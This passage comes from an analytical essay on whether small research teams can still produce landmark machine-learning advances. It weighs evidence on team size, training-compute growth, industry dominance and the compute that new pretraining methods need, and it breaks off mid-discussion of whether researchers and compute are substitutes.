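Even the exact share of landmarks that came from small teams would not show how likely a small team was to succeed. Suppose 1,000 small teams each have a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a landmark, and ten large laboratories each have a 30 per cent chance. On average, the small teams would produce five landmarks and the laboratories three, even though each laboratory was 60 times as likely to succeed. The individual odds matter to someone choosing one team to fund, while the total matters to someone asking whether any small team will produce a landmark.

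James Evans, a sociologist who studies research teams, says in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that most projects will fail. He says funders should therefore back many small, largely unconnected efforts, as a venture capitalist would.

Published compute figures have a similar gap because they leave out failed runs. The size of the gap varies by case. Goodfellow's first settings worked on the first night, so there was little to omit, but Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting AlexNet.

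Credit also tends to go to the people behind the best-known result. Sevilla and colleagues prefer to date the start of modern deep learning to 2010, though AlexNet is often treated as the starting point. Researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs by 2006, and by 2009 a Stanford group had used GPUs to train a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet's 60 million. Speech recognition researchers had largely accepted deep networks before the 2012 contest. Starting the history with three people in Toronto makes the advance look more sudden than it was and understates how many people contributed.

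### Do small teams disrupt and large teams develop?

In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, tested whether team size affects the kind of work people do. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Their main measure was the disruption index, which depends on whether later papers cite a work alone or together with the older works in its reference list:

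D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R).

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that later papers cite the work and never its references. A score of −1 means that every later paper that cites the work also cites at least one of its references.

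In the 2017 version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans found that single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent by disruption. The innovation researcher John Walsh points out in The Conversation's *Want disruptive research* that the effect appears even among teams of one to ten people, the range that matters for the five cases.

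Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared each scientist's papers with the same scientist's other papers and adjusted for subject, so differences between scientists and between subjects explain only part of the pattern. They also found that large teams often built on successful work by small ones, much as GPT-3 built on the Transformer. But small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, so small size alone doesn't seem to be enough.

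The study is much weaker evidence about machine learning. The pattern held in 90 per cent of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions included computing and engineering. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals. AlexNet, GANs and the Transformer all first appeared in conference papers. The software data don't fill this gap, because they track copied code on GitHub. In addition, 69 per cent of the software projects had the highest possible disruption score. The analysis also left out uncited works, about a third of the papers, so many failures are missing here too.

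Critics argue that the index penalises long reference lists. Suppose 100 later papers cite a work, of which 60 cite none of its references and 40 cite at least one, and another 100 papers cite only the references. The score is (60 − 40) / 200 = 0.10. If the same work had listed ten more references, perhaps 20 of those 60 papers would also have cited one of them, and another 200 papers would have cited only the references. The score would then be (40 − 60) / 400 = −0.05.

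In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) studied about 47 million publications and found that larger teams cite more references. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size instead of falling. They got the same result with a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. They also report that Nobel Prize-winning papers average 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same field and decade. However, deleting references changes more than the length of the list, and Huang and Xie do not claim that this test shows what causes the pattern.

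Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), arguing that the new index rates almost everything as disruptive. One of their examples, a 1995 physics paper that extended another group's discovery from rubidium to sodium atoms, scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one. This is partly because a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can never produce a negative score, so a long list of obscure references pushes the average up.

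This is a serious problem for an average that counts every reference equally. Huang and Xie also define a version that gives heavily cited references more weight, which might avoid the problem. Lin and colleagues give separate scores for four of the physics paper's twelve references. Weighting those four by approximate citation counts gives an average of about −0.34, which fits the view that the paper developed an earlier discovery. But Huang and Xie's main results use the equal-weight version.

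Lin and colleagues' evidence supports only half of the 2019 claim. They found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were more likely than single authors to produce work in the bottom 5 per cent for disruption, especially teams of ten or more. They did not report the same comparison for the top 5 per cent, so it remains unsettled whether small teams produce more of the most disruptive work.

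## Whether such episodes have become rarer

AlexNet's three-person team built one of the strongest systems of its day. Since 2022, small teams have almost stopped doing this for general-purpose models, but they still invent methods that other people then use in the strongest systems, as the Montréal group did with attention.

### How fast the leading models pulled away

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues corrected the doubling time to 5.7 months. Over ten years, the first rate would multiply compute by about 40 billion and the second by about 2 million.

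The two estimates cover different periods. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their own data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. They suggest that growth may have been very fast until 2017 and then slowed, or that fitting a single line through all the data makes growth look fast because the data include the very large systems that began with AlphaGo. The compute used by those large systems alone doubled only about every ten months, although that figure is based on just 16 systems.

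Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would need about 5,000 years to do the same work. Developers of newer models may have used more without disclosing it.

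Cheaper chips offset only part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. If compute grows fivefold a year, the cost of keeping up still rises about 3.4-fold a year. A group that can pay for 10 per cent of a leading run today could therefore pay for about 0.3 per cent of one in three years on the same budget.

### Who builds the notable models

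In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the shift towards companies, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* summarises their data. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. On 20 standard tests, companies had the leading model, alone or with a university, 26 per cent of the time in 2013 and 90 per cent in 2022.

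In 2020, when companies built nearly all the largest models, only 38 per cent of papers at the top ten AI conferences had an author from industry, up from 22 per cent in 2000. The papers without a company author may have had less influence, since *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others.

The Montréal groups behind GANs and attention used Canada's public research computers. Academic demand for GPUs on the national platform has grown 25-fold since 2013, and in the years before the Brookings article the platform could meet only 20 per cent of that demand.

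The newest count, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies built 87, universities built one, companies and universities built five together, and other organisations built two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. The count relies on Epoch AI's database, which leans towards expensive projects. But that can't explain why universities built only one model, since a model can also qualify through a record result or many citations.

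A company model can still come from a small team, as the Transformer did, so author lists are a useful second check. OpenAI's papers on GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have 4, 6 and 31 authors. The 2023 GPT-4 report lists more than 250 people, Meta's 2024 Llama 3 paper more than 500, and Google's 2025 Gemini 2.5 report more than 3,000. These lists exaggerate the growth of the core teams because they include people who tested the model, ran the computers or prepared the release. Even so, there is no public evidence that a team of ten or fewer trained any leading general-purpose model from scratch after 2022.

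### One big experiment or many small ones

In an email of 12 June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, a member of the AlexNet team who had co-founded OpenAI, offered an explanation of how university groups fell behind. He sent it to Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and a third person whose name is redacted. OpenAI (2024) published the email in December 2024 in response to Musk's lawsuit against the company. The explanation also appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which compiles emails from the court documents and OpenAI's own posts.

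Sutskever wrote that researchers can use a computer cluster to run one big experiment quickly or many experiments side by side. He attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly. In the past, a large cluster was good only for running many experiments, so "an academic lab could compete with Google". By 2017 engineers could combine hundreds of GPUs in one experiment, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

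Suppose a university has 8 GPUs, a company has 800, and a promising design takes a week to train on 8. If a single run can't use more than 8 GPUs, the company can test 100 designs in that week, but the university learns just as quickly whether its own best idea works. Once a run can use all 800, the company can use 100 times as much compute on one model in the same week, and the university would need almost two years to do the same.

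The size of a single training run had been limited by how researchers divide the work among GPUs. They usually give each GPU part of a batch of examples, and the GPUs must combine their results before every update. Adding GPUs means more communication or larger batches, and beyond some size a larger batch improves each update very little. According to OpenAI's 2018 survey, these diminishing returns made larger runs less worthwhile from 2014 to 2016, and then better methods and faster connections between chips raised the limit.

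In a second email, on 12 July 2017, Sutskever claimed that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He thought that researchers struggle to keep all the details in their heads when runs are longer, and choose a bigger model when runs are shorter. The cases fit this only loosely, since Goodfellow's first GAN took minutes to train and GPT-1 took a month.

The 95 per cent figure is an impression, and Sutskever had a reason to emphasise big experiments, because the same email asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months. The figure also fits AlexNet poorly, since Krizhevsky had spent a year on repeated trials. On the day of the email, Google's researchers posted "Attention Is All You Need", whose best model had been trained on a single machine with eight GPUs. Sutskever's explanation therefore accounts better for who could build the leading systems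 than for who would think of the next method.

Large companies now have both advantages. A March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs make up a minority of R&D compute spending. Much of the rest presumably pays for experiments, which a small team also has to run.

Small teams face other obstacles. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) write in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that peer reviewers ask for experiments at a scale most university laboratories can't afford, which makes many of them dependent on companies. Competitors can also make it harder to raise money. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, quoted by Willison (2026), chief executive Sam Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and doing so before Stability AI did.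 He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. OpenAI did not release such a model until August 2025.

### Six results since 2022

Small teams have continued to produce influential work despite these obstacles:

| Result | Date | People credited | Hardware or compute | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 5 | Up to 8 A100s | Became part of PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library |
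| Direct Preference Optimization | May 2023 | 6 | Models of up to 6 billion parameters | Meta used it for Llama 3.1 |
| Mamba | December 2023 | 2 | About 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the largest model | AI21, IBM and Nvidia combined it with attention |
| Muon | October 2024 | 7 | 8 H100s for 25 minutes per run | Moonshot AI used a version for Kimi K2 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | October 2025 | 1 | 4 H100s for two to three days | No known use in a leading system |
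| Johan Land's ARC-AGI-2 system | Early 2026 | 1 | Commercial models, about $39 per puzzle | Google soon passed its score |

FlashAttention, by Tri Dao and four colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo, makes attention faster without changing its result. Ordinary attention writes its whole table of scores to the GPU's main memory. A text of 8,000 tokens has 64 million scores for each head, and moving them to and from that memory takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fast internal memory and keeps only running totals.

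The earlier attention example shows why working in blocks gives the same answer. Its three scores became 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the tokens' values were 10, 20 and 30. After the first two tokens, the scores add up to 10.11 and the weighted values to 128.3. The third token raises these totals to 11.11 and 158.3, and dividing the second total by the first gives 14.2, as before. Researchers at Nvidia had described a similar calculation in 2018. Dao's team applied it to the whole of attention, including the backward pass, and wrote code that trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a popular implementation. PyTorch has included FlashAttention since March 2023, so many developers now use it without choosing it.

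Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from another Stanford group, simplified the way developers train a model on human preferences. The usual method first trained a separate network to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then adjusted the language model by trial and error to score well with that network. Rafael Rafailov and his colleagues showed mathematically that the language model could learn from the pairs directly. For each pair, the loss is

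L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]).

y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π_ref is that probability before this training began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the start, π/π_ref is 1 for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1.

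The Stanford group tested DPO on GPT-J and Pythia, two of EleutherAI's open models, so a university team benefited directly from the volunteers' work. A year later Meta used DPO to train Llama 3.1 405B. The older method, trial-and-error training, has since become important again for models that reason step by step, so DPO did not replace it everywhere.

Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao, by then at Princeton, designed Mamba as an alternative to attention. Like the older recurrent networks, it keeps a hidden state of fixed size, so processing a text twice as long takes about twice the work, not four times. It avoids the slow training of those networks because each update only multiplies the state and adds something to it. Two updates in a row, h₁ = a₁h₀ + b₁ and h₂ = a₂h₁ + b₂, combine into

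h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

A GPU can calculate the combined step before it has h₀, so it can work on many parts of a text at once. Because the multipliers depend on the current token, the network can keep some information and discard the rest.

The largest Mamba model had 2.8 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, which would have taken a server with eight A100s about 11 weeks. A leading conference rejected the paper in early 2024, but several companies have since built models that mix Mamba layers with attention layers. Mamba gave the field a useful component, though nobody has shown publicly that the strongest models use it.

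Muon is a replacement for the Adam training algorithm. Keller Jordan developed it for a public contest to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s. An ordinary update to a layer's weights often makes large changes in a few directions and hardly any in others. If the changes in two directions are 10 and 0.1, Muon makes both about 1, so that the layer also learns from the weaker signal. Muon cut the contest record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

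Jordan described Muon in a blog post with six co-authors, without publishing a conference paper. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot trained it with Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half a million times the compute of one of Jordan's record runs. The company's researchers had to change Muon to keep training stable at that size. A large team thus developed a small team's idea, as Wu, Wang and Evans would expect, and Jordan himself joined OpenAI.

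The Tiny Recursive Model had less influence. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at Samsung's laboratory in Montréal, trained a network with 7 million parameters to solve puzzles by repeatedly revising a draft answer. In the ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. She reported 45 per cent on the first version and 8 per cent on the harder second version, compared with 37 and 5 for Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But she trained the network on example grids from the same puzzles it was tested on, and it can only solve such puzzles. The result is evidence against the belief that reasoning puzzles need huge models, but it has not visibly changed how companies build their systems.

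Johan Land's program sent each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle to commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and compared and refined their answers. It scored 72.9 per cent, when the best result for GPT-5.2 alone was about 54 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think then reached 84.6 per cent in February 2026. Land showed that one person could get more out of the leading models than their makers had, at least for a few weeks, but he trained no model himself and depended completely on theirs.

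FlashAttention and DPO changed how developers train leading models, and Muon changed how they train at least one. So small teams still originate methods that large companies adopt. These six results can't show whether that happens as often as before, because they, like the five earlier cases, were chosen for having become well known. None has yet had as large an effect as the Transformer, but a year after the Transformer's publication, few people could have predicted its importance either.

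### Sutskever's argument of 2025

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that research needs some compute but not the largest amount available. He said that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. If anything, his guess was too high, since 64 P100s have a combined peak of about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and a single H100 can exceed that with the lower-precision numbers developers now use in training.

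Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. In his view, companies in the second period put their money into enlarging a known recipe, and few people tried anything new. He expected a return to research, this time with large computers.

Ilya Sutskever's position has changed over time. In February 2016 he told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that massive clusters "play a less important role". In June 2017 he attributed nearly all progress to big, fast experiments. Both emails are in OpenAI's collection. His interests changed too. He was asking for GPUs in 2017, but by 2025 he ran Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with far less computing power than OpenAI or Google, and needed investors to believe that this was enough. His motives don't make either argument wrong, but his 2025 examples were all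 successes, and he counted only the hardware used for published experiments, not for failed ones. Barnett's survey of 36 innovations is a better test of how much compute new ideas need.

The case for scale rests partly on discoveries that small models could not have revealed. GPT-3 learned tasks from a few examples in its input much better than OpenAI's smaller models, and a university group with eight GPUs could not have found out how much that ability would grow with model size. Scaling up had also often improved results before GPT-3. Varoquaux and colleagues point out that the AlexNet paper predicted better results from faster GPUs and bigger datasets, and later work confirmed this.

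But Varoquaux and colleagues also argue that performance on many tasks improves little beyond a certain model size, and that models of similar size differ as much as models of different sizes do. Stanford HAI reports that a recent open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matches Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters, and credits this to better selection of training data. Matching an existing model on several tests is easier than building the first one that good, so this is stronger evidence about catching up than about leading.

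The two positions are compatible if finding a new method takes little compute but showing that it works at scale takes a lot. Jordan discovered Muon's advantage in 25-minute runs, but he could not have shown on eight GPUs that it would work for a trillion-parameter model, which Moonshot went on to test.

### Inventions that companies keep secret

Google published the Transformer within months of starting the project, and the paper listed each author's contribution. Companies now publish much less about their best models. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without training code and only four had open-source code. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source code as were released without training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models.

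Secrecy could hide small-team work in two ways. Five people inside a company may have invented a method as important as attention, and outsiders would see only an improved product with hundreds of names on its report. A closed model may also use a method from a university without saying so, so outsiders cannot tell how widely the leading companies use Mamba or Muon. Nor can they check Sutskever's suggestion that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, had not needed an enormous amount of compute, because OpenAI never published enough about it.

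Any decline in famous small-team papers could therefore be partly due to researchers publishing less. But secrecy can't explain why no small outside group has built a leading model, since such a group would have good reason to announce its success.

### AI agents as research staff

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing code, could let a small team do the work of a larger one. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. This measures how much the researchers use agents, not how much more they discover. At that rate, use would grow 64-fold in six months, which suggests that large companies may gain more from agents than small teams with little money to spend.

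Mathematics is a useful comparison because most of its research needs few people and little equipment. Epoch AI found that authors acknowledged using AI in 4 per cent of mathematics preprints in April 2026 and 25 per cent in August. In 6 per cent of the August preprints, they credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI, but such a fast rise probably reflects a real change in how mathematicians work.

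Machine-learning research differs because somebody still has to pay for the training runs. Suppose a project takes six months of programming and analysis and two months of training. Agents that make the programming and analysis ten times faster would shorten the project from eight months to 2.6. If the project instead takes one month of programming and seven of training, the same agents would save less than a month. Agents should help small teams most with work like Jordan's, where each experiment takes minutes, and least with training a large model from scratch.

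## How much compute a new idea needs

Barnett's survey of the compute behind new methods covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Barnett picked these two models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail.

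### What 36 innovations cost

For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper, estimated the compute for every model the researchers had trained, and added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of their chips, because some methods need a lot of hardware for a short time. These examples come from both ends of his list, with speeds converted to Nvidia H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each:

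| Innovation | Year | Purpose | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits words into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| AdamW | 2017 | Improves the Adam training algorithm | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Divides the memory needed for training among GPUs | Negligible | 50 |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | Encodes the position of each token | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
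| PTD-P | 2021 | Combines three ways of dividing training among GPUs | Negligible | 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance model size against the amount of text | 1.1 × 10²³ | Not reported |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not reported |

The experiments behind multi-token prediction took more compute than training GPT-3, although the paper has only five authors.

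Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation. Eight of them divide up or reorder a calculation without changing its result, so the researchers could check them in a few training steps. The ninth is a program for splitting text into tokens. Five of the nine still required hardware faster than eight H100s. A university group that thought of a better way to coordinate hundreds of GPUs might therefore be unable to test it.

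Barnett then worked out which innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, on the order of 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half. In his table, 18 of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP. A server with eight H100s, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, does that much computation in under four days.

He also estimates that about half of the innovations would fit under a cap of eight H100s. This estimate is less certain because he has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 14 of those 23 stayed within the limit. Of the 13 without figures, 12 involved substantial training. If all 12 exceeded the limit, 15 of the 36 innovations, or 42 per cent, would fit.

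The innovations that fit under the GPT-2 cap all date from 2023 or earlier. Of the eight from 2024, one took 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and the others took at least 6.6 × 10²². Barnett excludes the nine innovations that needed almost no compute and estimates that the compute behind the rest grew 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 3.4. The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments almost doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about ten years on eight H100s.

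New ideas may need less compute than that trend suggests. Researchers tend to use the hardware they have, and Barnett found that projects with faster hardware used more operations. Compute for the leading language models has grown faster than the trend, about fivefold a year, so the typical innovation uses a shrinking fraction of the compute in a leading training run.

Barnett labels seven of the 36 innovations as academic, among them byte-pair encoding, AdamW and FlashAttention. Six of the seven took less than 10²¹ FLOP. Many more of the innovations came from small teams. Going by the authors in his reference list, groups of ten or fewer wrote 24 of the 36 papers, and 18 of those groups worked in industry. Small teams inside companies, such as the one that developed the Transformer, were therefore the most common source of useful pretraining methods.

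Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restricting AI development. The finding that compute limits alone would barely slow research supports the institute's case for broader restrictions. However, Barnett published the compute figure for every innovation, so anyone can check the count.

### Failed trials and other gaps

Barnett's totals leave out unpublished experiments. The amount they miss is hard to know for a single idea, but good measurements now exist for a family of models. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) tracked the GPU time used to build Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open language models. Development, which includes failed runs, tests of different settings and comparisons of training data, took 6.85 million GPU-hours, or 82 per cent of the total. The final training runs took the other 1.49 million.

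Fifteen of the 36 innovations would still have needed less than 10²¹ FLOP if every figure in Barnett's table were too low by a factor of 5.6. Eleven would still have needed less if the factor were 60, which is roughly what Krizhevsky's computer could have added in his year of work on AlexNet. The correction is smaller for pretraining alone, because development took 68.5 per cent of the compute for Olmo 3's pretraining and more than 91 per cent at each later stage.

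Failed runs may use only a small part of the compute spent on development. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, reports that failed runs used about a tenth of the model's development compute. Tests that removed one component at a time used another tenth. Runs shorter than one GPU-day made up 42 per cent of all runs but used a negligible share of the compute.

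Barnett also left out later work that tested a method in larger models. His approach would exclude Moonshot's work on adapting Muon, for example. His figures are therefore too low as estimates of the compute needed to get a method adopted. They also exclude the earlier research that each paper built on.

Barnett also could not include inventions that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept secret. Including them would probably raise the typical figure, because those companies have the most hardware. Including methods for post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason, would probably have lowered it in the period he studied, because those stages used much less compute. This may change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

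Developers also cite their own work more readily than other people's. DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3, and four of those five took more than 8 × 10²² FLOP. Without them, 58 per cent of the list, rather than 50 per cent, would fall below 10²¹ FLOP, so this bias makes new ideas appear to need more compute than they do.

Barnett's estimate of how many innovations a compute cap would have prevented may be too high, despite the missing trials. Researchers with less hardware could have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier.

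### Methods that improve with scale

A small experiment can be misleading if a method's advantage depends on the size of the model. Language models can't reduce their loss to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so researchers compare the avoidable part. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable loss by 10 per cent with an old method and by 20 per cent with a new one, but the new method starts out worse:

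| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable loss, old method | Avoidable loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.62 | 1.54 |
| 10²² | 1.18 | 0.79 |

A team that stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP would abandon the new method. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten days on four typical 2018 GPUs, the new method is slightly ahead, and the old one would need about three times as much compute to match it. At 10²² FLOP, the old method would need about 7,000 times as much.

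In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, based mainly at MIT, tested whether real innovations behave like this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that better methods made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group tried to trace that gain to particular methods.

Researchers replaced the modern components of a small Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that had been standard before 2017. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains from each improvement gives 21.7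 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

To reach a lower loss, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the Transformer's avoidable loss by about 19 per cent and the LSTM's by about 14 per cent. An early Transformer and a modern one improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the changes made between the two bring roughly the same benefit at any size.

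The group then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth a factor of 352. Another 3.7 came from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which corrected earlier advice to spend too much compute on larger models and too little on more text. Everything else they included was worth 2.6. Together these make

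352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

Because gains multiply, the group compared their logarithms. Measured this way, the two innovations that depend on size account for 88 per cent of the total gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, all progress in methods since 2012 might amount to only a 20-fold gain.

The exact factors are very uncertain. By the usual shortcut for estimating compute, the group's largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so they extrapolated the curves by a factor of about 65,000. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. Better settings might also have helped the LSTMs, which researchers have studied much less at different sizes. The general finding is more certain, because the Transformer's lead grew within the range the group tested. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

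The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better training data or many small innovations could explain the difference. The earlier estimate may also be too high. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting a bias in the choice of models could reduce it about tenfold.

These results fit Barnett's survey better than they first appear to. The Transformer brought the largest gain that depends on scale, yet its published experiments took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It already outperformed existing models on one machine, so its inventors didn't need to know how much its advantage would grow with scale. The Chinchilla laws, the other innovation whose gain depends on scale, took about 2,600 times as much compute. They corrected rules that OpenAI researchers had derived partly from models that were too small. A small team can find a method that already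 works better at small scale, but it will probably miss one that works worse until it is scaled up.

Forethought's August 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that even more of the progress depends on scale. Gundlach's group had assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, bring a constant twofold gain. Two other studies estimated different gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, but both found that the gain grows with compute. Filtering the training data, by contrast, may help small models but eventually hold large ones back.

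The essay also argues that more compute makes such methods easier to discover. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM at the scale companies now use. On this view, large companies would eventually find most of what small teams miss. It is less clear whether the same applies to post-training, where nobody has made a comparable measurement.

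A small group also gains less from other people's inventions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Gundlach's work, which puts efficiency gains at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year for the leading models. Over five years, these rates would make a small training run about 8 times more efficient and a leading one about 98 times more efficient.

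### How much companies spend on experiments

Companies spend most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion in R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent of $141 million at MiniMax.

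Some of the remaining money went to generating training data and to models that the companies never released, rather than to looking for new ideas. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. The OpenAI total is less reliable than the other two because Epoch AI estimated it from press reports of documents shown to investors. Those documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI had spread its research costs over two years.

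Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from published papers or train on a stronger model's outputs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share would also be about 12 per cent without its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain. Three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right.

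OpenAI has far more hardware than a university group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute that year for research and development. Half of those chips would fill more than 100,000 eight-GPU servers. OpenAI could in principle run every experiment a university group can think of, but it would still need people to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

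### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

Economists ask whether two inputs, such as workers and machines, are substitutes or complements, and the same question applies to researchers and compute. If they are substitutes, a team with few GPUs can compensate by designing its experiments more carefully. If they are complements, each is of little use without the other, so extra talent can't make up for a lack of compute.

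Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant.

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. σ measures how easily compute and employees can replace each other. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company uses four times as much compute per employee when σ is 2, and the same amount as before when σ is 0. The two inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

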